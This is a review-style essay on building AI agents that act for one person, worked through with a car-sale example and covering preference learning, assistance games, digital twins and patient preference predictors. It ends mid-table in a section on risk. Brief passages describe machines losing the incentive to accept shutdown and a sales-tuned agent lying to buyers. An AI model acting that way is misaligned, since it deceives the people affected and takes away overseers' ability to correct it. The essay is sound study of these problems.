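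Her answers would also be a different kind of data from her emails, which show what she did. In step 3 she reports what she would have done. She is perhaps answering in the evening with no buyer waiting, and she may report an honest reply where she would really have lied. That is an error in the data for someone who wants the agent to reproduce her conduct, but her answers are better data than her emails for someone who wants it to do what she approves of.

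*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that copying from records alone is less fragile than the older analysis suggests. Its analysis treats whole conversations, rather than single messages, as the unit. Suppose the owner always does the same thing in the same situation, and the developer is choosing among a limited number of candidate policies that includes the owner's. If the chosen policy reproduces every reply in a large number of recorded conversations, it is unlikely to depart from the owner's policy anywhere in a new one. The probability of a departure depends on the number of recorded conversations and candidate policies, but not on conversation length.

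The harm done by each departure still matters. If every message counts equally, a longer conversation can contain more bad messages, and the expected loss grows in proportion to T but not to its square. If only the final outcome counts, such as whether the car sells for a fair price, the expected loss no longer depends on length. The earlier example is still correct, because it held the error rate at 1 per cent whatever the length. But Foster, Block and Misra point out that longer recordings also contain more evidence about the owner, provided that she follows the same rule throughout. If she follows one rule when opening a sale and another when haggling, the developer has more to learn, and the advantage of longer recordings shrinks.

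They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, questioning the expert during training can't in general improve on copying from records. An agent whose owner has made hundreds of sales might therefore not need to ask her anything. But the owner here has sold little besides a washing machine, and her agent will meet buyers unlike any she has dealt with.

### From conduct to goals

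An agent that only copies its owner also makes no use of its greater speed and memory. If it knew what the owner wanted from the sale, it could use both to pursue that goal.

In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, a developer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high score. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the basic condition. If the expert follows a policy π and is choosing optimally, then in every situation s and for every available action a,

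Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and then carries on as usual.

A reward of zero for everything satisfies this condition, because every action is then as good as every other. So do many less trivial rewards. If the owner refuses £3,800 for her car from a dealer and accepts £4,000 from a neighbour, she may want the extra £200, dislike dealers, or hope to borrow the car back. Ng and Russell preferred small rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one. These rules yield an answer, but they reflect the researchers' idea of a natural goal rather than knowledge of the person.

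More observations can help show whether the owner minds dealers. If another dealer offers £4,000 and she accepts, she probably doesn't. But LaCroix (2024) points out in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that the method wrongly assumes people choose optimally for their goals, a problem that remains however many offers she receives.

### Three owners with one record

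Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much this assumption matters. They divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a *planner* p, which describes how she turns wants into choices. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same policy.

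Three extreme explanations fit an owner who denies faults whenever she is short of money:

| Explanation | What she wants when short of money | How she chooses | What she does | What would serve her goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational person with a goal | To deny faults | She does what serves her goal best | Denies the fault | Denying it |
| A person who defeats the opposite goal | To admit faults | She does what serves her goal worst | Denies the fault | Admitting it |
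| A person with a fixed habit | Nothing | She repeats the habit | Denies the fault | Nothing in particular |

All three explanations predict her next reply equally well, so watching her longer can't show which is right. An agent that only had to forecast her behaviour could use any of them, but one that had to serve her goal would lie to the buyer if it accepted the first explanation and tell him the truth if it accepted the second.

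Choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out the second one, even though it looks absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. Explaining the owner's conduct as habit requires a description of what she does in each situation and almost nothing else. To describe her as rational, a programmer can write a reward function that gives one point for doing exactly that. To describe her as self-defeating, the programmer puts a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. Each explanation is therefore about as short as one that fits her conduct can be.

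In a believable account, the owner values honesty, needs money, and panics when her rent is overdue. This account is longer than the three in the table because it has to describe her values and weaknesses separately, so it contains information that her conduct alone doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that someone looking for the shortest explanation is likely to choose one of those three instead.

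They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which no amount of observation can supply. One might assume that people usually serve their goals in routine matters, which would count against the explanation that the owner is self-defeating. One might also assume that regret is evidence of a mistake, so the £50 she sent the buyer of her washing machine would suggest that her lie was a mistake. Without that assumption, the payment can be made to fit the rational explanation by adding a goal of sending refunds a few weeks after lying.

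Every inference from evidence needs assumptions, and physics is possible even though physicists must assume that the laws of nature won't change tomorrow. But a physicist with bad assumptions will usually make some bad predictions and notice, whereas an agent can predict its owner's conduct perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants. Its designers would have to learn of the error from something other than her choices, such as her complaints, and they would need an assumption about what complaints mean. The argument therefore rules out learning goals from conduct alone, but it leaves open whether a few ordinary assumptions about people would be good enough for selling a car.

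### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the machine only watches the owner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, that one human and one machine play together. At each step both of them act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_M; θ). The reward depends on the situation s, the two actions a_H and a_M, and θ, which represents the human's goal. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with probabilities for the different values of θ and revises them as it sees what she does. Because they share the reward, the machine can do well only by finding out what she wants and helping her get it.

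An example shows when the agent should ask. A buyer offers £3,900 with eleven days of the month left. Accepting is worth £200 more to the owner than waiting if she is in a hurry, but £300 less if she isn't, because a better offer would probably come. The agent estimates from her emails that there is a 70 per cent chance she is in a hurry.

- Accepting without asking is worth 0.7 × £200 − 0.3 × £300 = £50 on average.
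- If the agent asks and follows her answer, it accepts only when she is in a hurry. This is worth 0.7 × £200 = £140, or £120 if the interruption costs her £20.

The agent should ask. If it were 95 per cent sure that she was in a hurry, accepting at once would be worth £175 and asking only £170, so it should accept without asking. With these figures, it should ask whenever it is less than about 93 per cent sure.

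The agent couldn't have learned this by watching, because the owner has never had an offer of £3,900 with eleven days to go, but it can ask her about that exact choice. The owner may also behave differently if she knows the agent is learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person's best behaviour in such a game may differ from what she would do alone. The owner might, for instance, refuse an offer she was nearly willing to accept, to make her limit clear to the agent.

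Uncertainty about the goal can also make a machine easier to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses a machine that can act at once or first give a human the chance to switch it off. If the machine is unsure what she wants and she chooses rationally, waiting is at least as good as acting at once, because she will stop it only when stopping is better for her. This reason to wait weakens as the machine assumes she is less rational. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) presents cases in which a programmer's mistake about the possible rewards removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

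The game also assumes that the human knows θ, which people often don't. Suppose that similar cars sell for £5,000, but the owner doesn't know this and tells the agent to take £4,000. If the agent assumes that she knows the market, it will infer that a quick sale is worth £1,000 to her, and it may then give away money in other deals. An agent that allowed for ignorance would tell her the going price before concluding anything about her priorities.

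Errors about her rationality are harder to correct. Researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. For a choice between lying and telling the truth, the usual formula is

P(lie) = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more the person values the result of lying, and β is how reliably she acts on her preferences. If the owner lies in three conversations out of ten, βΔ is about −0.85. The negative sign means that she prefers honesty, but the record fixes only the product of the two numbers. A mild preference that she follows fairly reliably fits as well as one ten times as strong that she follows a tenth as reliably. These would justify very different decisions about how much money the agent should give up to avoid a lie.

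Her lies also aren't random. If she lies every time her rent is overdue and never otherwise, an agent that knows about the rent and uses this formula will infer that she strongly prefers lying when it is overdue. The extra detail about her situation makes her easier to predict, but it also makes the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion about her values.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were few possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant predicts what the person will do and what she wants, and plans ahead under that uncertainty. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning, and it reduced the number of actions that human participants needed. This is good evidence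 that assistance games can be solved with a very large number of goals. But a builder's mistakes are mostly misplaced blocks, and she has no buyer or seller to deal with, so the experiment doesn't test the cases in which a model of human irrationality matters most.

### Does alignment need language?

LaCroix thinks that all this work pays too little attention to language. His main claim is that linguistic communication is necessary for *robust* value alignment, meaning alignment between agents with complex aims in complex surroundings. The premises of his central argument are that the alignment problem is a kind of principal-agent problem, that such problems are fundamentally about transferring information rather than conflicting values, and that language is uniquely good at transferring information because speakers can combine words into new sentences as specific as they need.

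He supports the second premise with two cases. In the first, the principal and agent want different things, but the principal has all the relevant information. Economists have shown that in their standard model she could then write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what she would have done herself, so conflicting values alone don't cause the problem. In the second, the principal picks a number and both win if the agent guesses it. Their aims are identical, but the agent will probably guess wrong because it doesn't know the number, so the problem can arise without conflicting values.

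The number game fits the car agent well, since good will alone wouldn't tell it whether the owner is in a hurry. The contract case is a poor fit because, in the economists' model, the principal lacks information about the agent, such as its skills or what it does when she isn't looking, while LaCroix's remedy mostly concerns giving a machine information about a person's values. Even if she knew everything about the agent, a contract would control it only if it cared about payment or penalties. An agent that a provider had tuned to close sales could understand perfectly that its owner wanted honesty and still lie, and she would need someone to retrain it. LaCroix's later account of three axes lists mistaken objectives separately from missing information.

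LaCroix's other argument starts from the failure of early AI systems, whose programmers had to write a rule for every contingency. Modern systems learn their behaviour much more flexibly, but developers still give them fixed objectives. LaCroix expects these to be just as brittle as the rules and thinks that people need some way to keep revising them. He rejects inverse reinforcement learning, which learns the objective from behaviour, as an alternative. He argues that behaviour is too ambiguous, and that asking someone what she prefers is much faster than waiting for her to show it. In high-stakes cases there may be no time to wait, and values change in the meantime.

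These reasons strongly support his weaker claim, that language is very valuable, but they don't show that it is necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to language. When the owner says "I want to be honest with buyers", she is also behaving, and the agent can infer her goal from the sentence only if it assumes that people usually mean what they say. Asking helps because that assumption is more plausible than most of those an observer would need to interpret silent behaviour.

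LaCroix doubts that language models have changed much. In his view, they learn which words tend to follow which, and their users read meaning into the output. But he accepts that a merely functional understanding might be enough to solve some problems of missing information. The car sale seems to be one of them. If the owner writes "don't discuss the gearbox until I've phoned you" and the agent waits for her call, the agent has received the information, whichever theory of meaning is right.

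### Fitting a language model to one user

Developers usually build a surrogate by taking a language model already trained on a large amount of other people's writing and adapting it to one user. This reduces how much they need to observe her. They can draw on her history, her feedback or principles she states, and many systems combine these.

The easiest way to use an owner's history is to leave the model unchanged and add relevant parts of the history to its input. When a buyer makes an offer, for example, software searches the owner's emails for earlier offers and gives the model the most similar ones along with the new message. This works with three emails as well as with three thousand, because the model relies on its general training for anything the emails don't cover. But the agent may then haggle like an average seller while seeming to know its owner. New emails take effect immediately,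 but the old ones remain searchable, so the search may return a preference the owner has since abandoned.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system that goes further and watches the user's screen. It writes short statements about the user, such as that she is preparing for a friend's wedding, gives each a degree of confidence, and revises them as new evidence arrives. This handles change better than relying on old emails, and the user can read and correct the statements. But the system still infers goals from behaviour. A car owner who spends an evening reading about gearbox repairs may be planning to fix the car, put a price on the fault, or find out how easily a buyer would notice it.

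A model may ignore a preference it has stored, which is a separate failure from not learning the preference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested whether models respected a preference that the user had stated earlier in the conversation. Without reminders, most of the models did so less than 10 per cent of the time after ten turns. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang et al., 2025) simulated users whose preferences and circumstances changed over many sessions. Leading models of the time chose the reply that fitted the user's current situation only about half the time. Newer models have probably improved on these figures.

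A developer can instead use behaviour cloning to train the model further on the user's writing, usually by adjusting a small set of extra parameters kept only for her. The model can then pick up habits that no search would find, such as how she softens a refusal, but this takes many more examples than search does. The model also reproduces habits she regrets, and the developer has to retrain it when she changes.

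Feedback works differently, because the user judges what the agent produces. Typically she sees two replies and picks the better one. Nobody wants to do this hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's preferences are mixtures of a few common ingredients. They write a user's reward for a reply y to a message x as

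r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λₖφₖ(x, y)

The system learns the functions φ, which might correspond to brevity or warmth, from many people's choices. For a new user it has to estimate only the weights λ, which takes about ten answers. Human judges preferred the resulting replies to a standard model's 67 per cent of the time.

The system needs so little data because it treats each new user as a mixture of earlier ones, so it can represent only users who resemble such mixtures. If hardly anyone in the original data cared whether sellers disclose faults without being asked, no choice of weights will represent an owner who cares about it a great deal. When her preferences change, the system can re-estimate the weights from a few new answers if it gives the old ones less influence. However, an unusual answer alone doesn't show whether she has changed her mind or was just tired.

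Stated principles need the least data. A single sentence such as "Never deny a fault, but don't mention one unless the buyer asks" covers conversations that haven't happened yet. The owner can also change it in seconds and check the new wording. But people find it hard to think of such rules in advance. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), a model interviewed users with open-ended questions before acting for them. The interviews were often more informative than instructions the users wrote unaided, and took them no more effort.

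*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) derives principles from feedback. A language model reads a person's choices between replies and proposes rules that would explain them. The method keeps the rules that best reproduce those choices, and the user can inspect the resulting list. If she has twice preferred a short reply that left out a gearbox fault, either "be brief" or "conceal faults" would fit her choices. Asking her which rule she meant would take one question. Her choices alone would distinguish the rules only if she also saw a short reply that admitted the fault.

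## How closely AI systems reproduce a particular person's choices

An agent will get some of its owner's choices wrong, however it learns about her. Whether it makes too many mistakes depends partly on how well people who know her would predict her choices, and on how reliably she repeats them herself. There is plenty of medical evidence on both, because doctors often have to ask relatives what an unconscious patient would want.

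### What relatives get right

Most American states tell relatives in this position to use substituted judgement. Researchers test whether relatives can do this by asking patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asking the relatives to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

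Later figures are similar. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71 per cent in studies that included dementia, with a range from 33 to 100. Both extremes come from one study of 14 pairs, in which all the surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. That study is tiny, but it suggests that some relatives misjudge the illness rather than the patient. The evidence on whether talking beforehand helps is also more mixed than the 2006 review implied. Among the studies Clayton and colleagues list, one of 300 pairs found that detailed conversations were associated with better predictions, while one of 2,750 pairs found no such benefit.

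A high percentage can also mean very little. A 2013 study of imagined strokes, confusingly also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about a drug that dissolves blood clots. The surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes for everyone would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Of the five patients who would have refused, the surrogates identified one. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

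κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairing the same answers at random would give 95.1 per cent agreement. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared relatives' predictions with those of a rule that is the same for every patient. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the relatives in 78.4 per cent. Both figures exceed 68 per cent, probably because the scenarios that suited the comparison were easier than most. In those scenarios,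 knowing the patient personally helped prediction about as much as knowing what most Americans want. Real decisions may go worse, since relatives at a bedside are frightened and tired, and nobody can check their predictions against what an unconscious patient wants.

### How often people repeat their own answers

Patients change their answers too. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Changes were more common in studies that asked patients more often. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. It found that 86 per cent gave a stable rating to the importance of being comfortable, but only 61 per cent did so for extending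 life, the subject of most questions put to relatives.

This inconsistency limits how accurate anyone can expect a copy to be. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. A copy that reproduced all her first answers would match only 80 of the second set. She may have changed the other 20 because she was in a different mood, misread a question or reconsidered, and nobody could tell from her first answers which ones she would change. Researchers therefore often report *normalised accuracy*, the share of a person's answers that the copy predicts correctly divided by the share that the person repeats.

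The car owner's own consistency is a useful benchmark for an agent's accuracy, but an agent can exceed it. If she lies three times in ten, with no pattern, she agrees with her own earlier answers 58 per cent of the time and with an always truthful agent 70 per cent of the time. That agent's normalised accuracy would be 1.21 (70 divided by 58), although it would never predict a lie.

### Interviews with a thousand people

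*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to copy individuals. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript and told it to imitate that person. The participants and their simulations then took the same tests: 177 questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes), a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five psychology experiments. The participants took the tests again two weeks later.

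On the General Social Survey, the simulations chose the participant's own answer 68.85 per cent of the time, and participants repeated their answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline result:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The average simulation got about 55 of the 177 questions wrong, not the 27 or so that a 15 per cent error rate would give. The participants themselves changed about 33 of their answers.

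The division also raises scores most for copies of inconsistent people. A copy that is right 54 per cent of the time about someone who repeats 60 per cent of her answers scores 0.90, while one that is right 72 per cent of the time about someone who repeats 90 per cent scores only 0.80. Normalising is fair for judging the method, since a participant's change of mind shouldn't count against it. But if an agent acts on its predictions, the raw errors all affect its owner.

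Park and colleagues also simulated people from their age, gender, race and political views alone. These simulations had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, which made them less accurate than the interview simulations. In a 2026 revision, the researchers repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that were too close to questions in the interview. The interview simulations were right 69.4 per cent of the time. Although the questions differed slightly, two years of progress in language models seem to have changed this figure very little.

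Adding the participants' answers to other survey questions helped more. In a check on 200 participants, simulations with both interviews and survey answers matched the person's answers 73 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for simulations from demographics. Participants matched their own earlier answers 80 per cent of the time when asked again. Part of the gain came from finding or inferring answers from the interviews, which contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. For instance, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work without knowing anything about how she makes decisions.

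Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Twins against simple guesses

Researchers use the term *digital twin* for a model that answers new questions as a particular real person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building these twins, with answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. Twins built from it reached an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after normalising.

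Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy and sharing news articles, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers. Several of the researchers had helped to build Twin-2K-500, so they had no obvious reason to want the twins to fail.

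Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the distance between a person's answer and their AI twin's answer, with the distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, despite giving the wrong answer. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers too.

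| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Her answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive when compared with the other rows. The difference between the full twins and the demographic ones was not statistically significant. A guesser can also score well on this measure by avoiding extremes. If people's answers were spread evenly along the scale, always picking the midpoint would score 0.75.

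The full twins were better at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two women of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might say 3 for both, while full twins might say 3 and 5. All four guesses are one point off, but only the full twins put the women in the right order. Still, a correlation of 0.197 is weak, and the researchers compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

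Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their main results, and several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, performed no better overall. Their twins resembled the model's generic answers more than the people. In the 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on demographics had the same fault, but those based on interviews and survey answers were closer to the person. The two studies used different models, data and questions, so comparing them can't establish which of these made the difference. The questions probably matter, since knowing someone's attitudes should help more in predicting their answers to another attitude survey than their choices in an unfamiliar experiment.

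Training a model to be a good assistant may make it worse at imitating people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of digital twins built from socio-economic data, describes recent work with the Psych-201 benchmark. That work found that the later stages of training made models match human behaviour less closely across model families, and that giving a chat model a persona didn't improve its predictions about individuals.

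### One person or the average

Digital twins can describe a group well while being wrong about many of its members. If 60 of 100 car owners would mention a faulty gearbox to a buyer, and 60 of their twins would too, the twins' average is exactly right. But if the twins are matched to owners at random, only about 52 will agree with their own owner. A program that predicts disclosure for everyone would put the rate at 100% instead of 60%, but it would be right about 60 owners.

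The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies were imperfect even at predicting averages. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation, which makes it roughly as informative as the average answer of ten real people. Park and colleagues' original simulations reproduced four of five experimental effects, the same four that their participants did. In the revision, however, even the simulations with the richest data exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of about five. Such a forecast might still be useful to a company choosing between two advertisements, because the company only needs to know which one most people prefer. But a surrogate that treats its one principal as the average customer serves her badly.

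### Predicting a patient's wishes

Bioethicists considered the same problem before anyone built digital twins. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. It would use surveys and facts such as a patient's age, religion and education to estimate what that patient would want. The 2007 rule that predicted patients' wishes as accurately as their relatives did was a crude forerunner, since it used only what most people want.

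Some critics object to deciding a patient's treatment from statistics about people of the same age or race. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains that these critics are concerned about autonomy and think the decision should reflect the patient's own values. Earp and colleagues tried to address this concern in 2024 with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Their predictor, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on material the patient had produced, such as social media posts.

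A model given detailed data about a person may still not make predictions specific to that person. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins given 500 of a person's answers predicted that person's other answers no more accurately than twins given 14 demographic facts. A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could likewise read all of a patient's emails and still predict what most people her age want. This would be hard to notice because the prediction would come with details from her life.

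A useful trial would therefore compare a P4's predictions with the most common answer, a demographic predictor, the patient's relatives and her own answers when asked again, all on the same scenarios. It should also include cases in which patients disagree. If 195 patients out of 200 want the same drug, a P4 can score 97.5 per cent by predicting that drug for everyone. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that doctors most need to know a patient's values when no treatment is clearly best and the choice depends on how she weighs the risks. Even if a P4 did well in such a trial, this would show only that it predicts what competent people say about imagined illnesses.

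### Choices with money at stake

The economic games in Park and colleagues' study come closer to real action, because participants could earn real money and their choices could cost them some of it. In one game, a participant divides money between herself and somebody else. In others, she decides whether to trust a partner, cooperate with one or pay into a common pot. The games are also a modest test of moral conduct, because they show how she treats other people.

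The simulations predicted these choices poorly. In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. Random guesses were off by 0.39, and predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. Simulations built from demographics were off by 0.27, and those built from interviews and survey answers by 0.29. When participants made the choices a second time, they differed from their first answers by only 0.21, so their choices were somewhat stable. A model fine-tuned on participants' responses reached 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

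Park and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the simulations choosing too much like rational players who maximise their earnings. They also suggest that interviews capture the values people express, but not how people weigh those values against money or reputation. Peng and colleagues found a different error in their questionnaires, where the twins did worse when one answer was more socially desirable and seemed to prefer that answer. A simulation of the car owner might therefore be too virtuous when asked about her principles and too focused on money when it bargains, and neither result would show whether she would mention the gearbox.

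The games measure how closely a simulation's choices match the person's own, but not whether she would want it to choose that way for her. Someone who splits money equally face to face might want her agent to bargain harder, or might be embarrassed if it did. To test what she wants, researchers would have to let an agent act for her, show her everything it did, and compare its actions with wishes she had recorded beforehand and with her verdict afterwards. Asking only afterwards would credit the agent with choices she had merely got used to.

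### Answering as someone and acting for her

Some faults in a digital twin would be useful in a surrogate. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when their human counterparts got them wrong. This makes them worse copies, but someone selling online would want her agent to know the website's fees even if she doesn't. Some human surrogates also don't see their job as predicting what the person would choose. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but the other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

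The tasks differ as well. A questionnaire offers a few fixed answers, and a wrong answer usually doesn't change the next question. An agent selling a car has to think of the options itself, and each message affects what the buyer writes next. Suppose a simulation matches its owner on 73 per cent of decisions, and a sale involves ten of them. If the errors are independent, it will match her on all ten only about 4 per cent of the time. But on the same assumption, someone who repeats her own choices 80 per cent of the time would repeat all ten only about 11 per cent of the time. It is therefore unreasonable to test whether an agent can reproduce a whole negotiation, and it makes more sense to ask whether it goes wrong on the decisions she cares about.

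*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) offers a way to decide when a simulated person is a valid stand-in for a real one. It divides the sources of an agent's behaviour into two layers. The *foundational* layer includes the model's architecture, memory and representations, which determine what the agent is able to do. The *modulation* layer includes its role, goals, instructions, incentives and the others it interacts with, which influence how it uses those abilities. Whether an agent can stand in for people depends on the model, the task and which layer matters for that task.

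By this standard, the most defensible use of a twin is to predict an attitude close to ones the person has already expressed. Such a prediction might help an agent decide which question to ask its owner, though at 73 per cent it is a poor substitute for her answer. The results of the economic games don't support using a twin to predict how generous or trusting a particular person will be. A negotiation depends heavily on goals, incentives and the other side's replies, so a good questionnaire score can't show that a twin would predict a person's choices in one. Showing that requires testing the same model, with the same instructions, on negotiations. If the provider later replaces the model or rewrites the instructions, the old result may no longer hold.

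Zhang and colleagues also suggest tracing a behaviour to its source by changing the agent's role, goal or partners. If the behaviour persists, it probably comes from the foundational layer. If it changes, the modulation layer is the likelier source. For example, a tester could run the car agent on the same owner's emails in two sets of trials, telling it to sell quickly in the first and to get the best price in the second. If the agent denies the gearbox fault only in the second set, the goal is causing the lie, and a better model of the owner's personality might not remove it.

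The framework is conceptual, with no new experiments, and its rule can mislead. If every trial includes the same hidden instruction from the provider, the resulting behaviour will persist through all of them. An outside tester who can't see or change that instruction may then attribute the behaviour to the model instead.

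## Judging a single choice or the sum of many agents' choices

A provider that rewrites the car agent's instructions changes how the agent behaves for every owner at once. Each owner sees one sale, but the provider knows its software will handle thousands. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has shown that this difference matters even if the owner and the provider care about exactly the same things, because a risk that is reasonable to avoid once may be unreasonable to avoid a hundred times.

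### Whose proxy

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) treats artificial agents as *moral proxies*, which make decisions on behalf of people. Her *moral proxy problem* is that it is often unclear which people they represent. An artificial agent may stand in for a *low-level agent*, usually its user, who would otherwise have faced the choice herself, or for a *high-level agent*, such as a designer or regulator, who can set the behaviour of many artificial agents together. Designers acting for a driver would ask what her car should do when somebody stumbles beside the road, while designers acting for a regulator would ask how many people will die if every car follows a given rule.

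Sometimes the perspectives differ because the agents affect one another. Thoma's short LSE article *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) points out that a regulator can look for the driving styles that are safest in combination, while a single driver has to take the other cars' behaviour as given. Thoma is more interested in cases without such interaction.

A surrogate is defined only by whose interests it pursues, so having one principal does not make it a low-level proxy by definition. The company that writes the agent's rules may still have to consider their total effect.

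One of Thoma's two arguments for the user's perspective concerns fair responsibility. If only users can plausibly answer for what their agents do in some area, it would be unfair to blame them for choices that they had no part in designing and that make sense only as part of a policy for everyone. As Thoma says, this argument assumes that only users can be responsible, which is disputed, and that the two perspectives sometimes justify different choices. The argument is much weaker if designers can answer for the rules they write.

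Her other argument is based on liberal neutrality, the idea that governments and powerful companies shouldn't impose one answer to a question on which reasonable people disagree. If some car owners would take a safe offer and others would hold out for more, the provider can respect them all by letting each owner decide for their own agent.

### One life for certain or a chance of three

A person is *risk averse* about something if she will accept less of it on average to make a bad result less likely. In Thoma's example, someone takes £100 for certain over a 50 per cent chance of £300, although the gamble pays £150 on average. Economists usually explain this by saying that each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before. In Thoma's seminar talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, the person values money at its square root, so the certain £100 is worth √100 = 10 to her and the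 gamble only 0.5 × √300 ≈ 8.7.

Someone who values every pound equally and still takes the £100 shows *pure* risk aversion. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules this out if "utility" measures how much an outcome is really worth. AI designers usually follow the same theory and build an agent to choose whatever has the highest average score under its reward function. Such an agent is *risk neutral*, since only the average affects its choice.

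Thoma doubts that morality requires this, and gives two cases to explain why. In the first, an artificial rescue centre has one team to send to one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at Accident 1, while at Accident 2 it would have a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody. All the lives are equally valuable, so the third life saved is worth as much as the first. A risk-neutral centre chooses Accident 2, which saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose Accident 1, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. If the chance of saving three were only 34 per cent, the average would be 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre would still choose Accident 2. She finds it very hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain instead.

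Now suppose that a designer has to choose one rule for 100 such cases, and that success in one has no bearing on success in another. Always going to Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of its saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5 per cent. The exact figure is about 0.04 per cent, because the team would have to fail at least 67 times. The advantage builds up with the number of cases:

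| Number of cases | Saved by the cautious rule | Average saved by the risky rule | Chance that the risky rule saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
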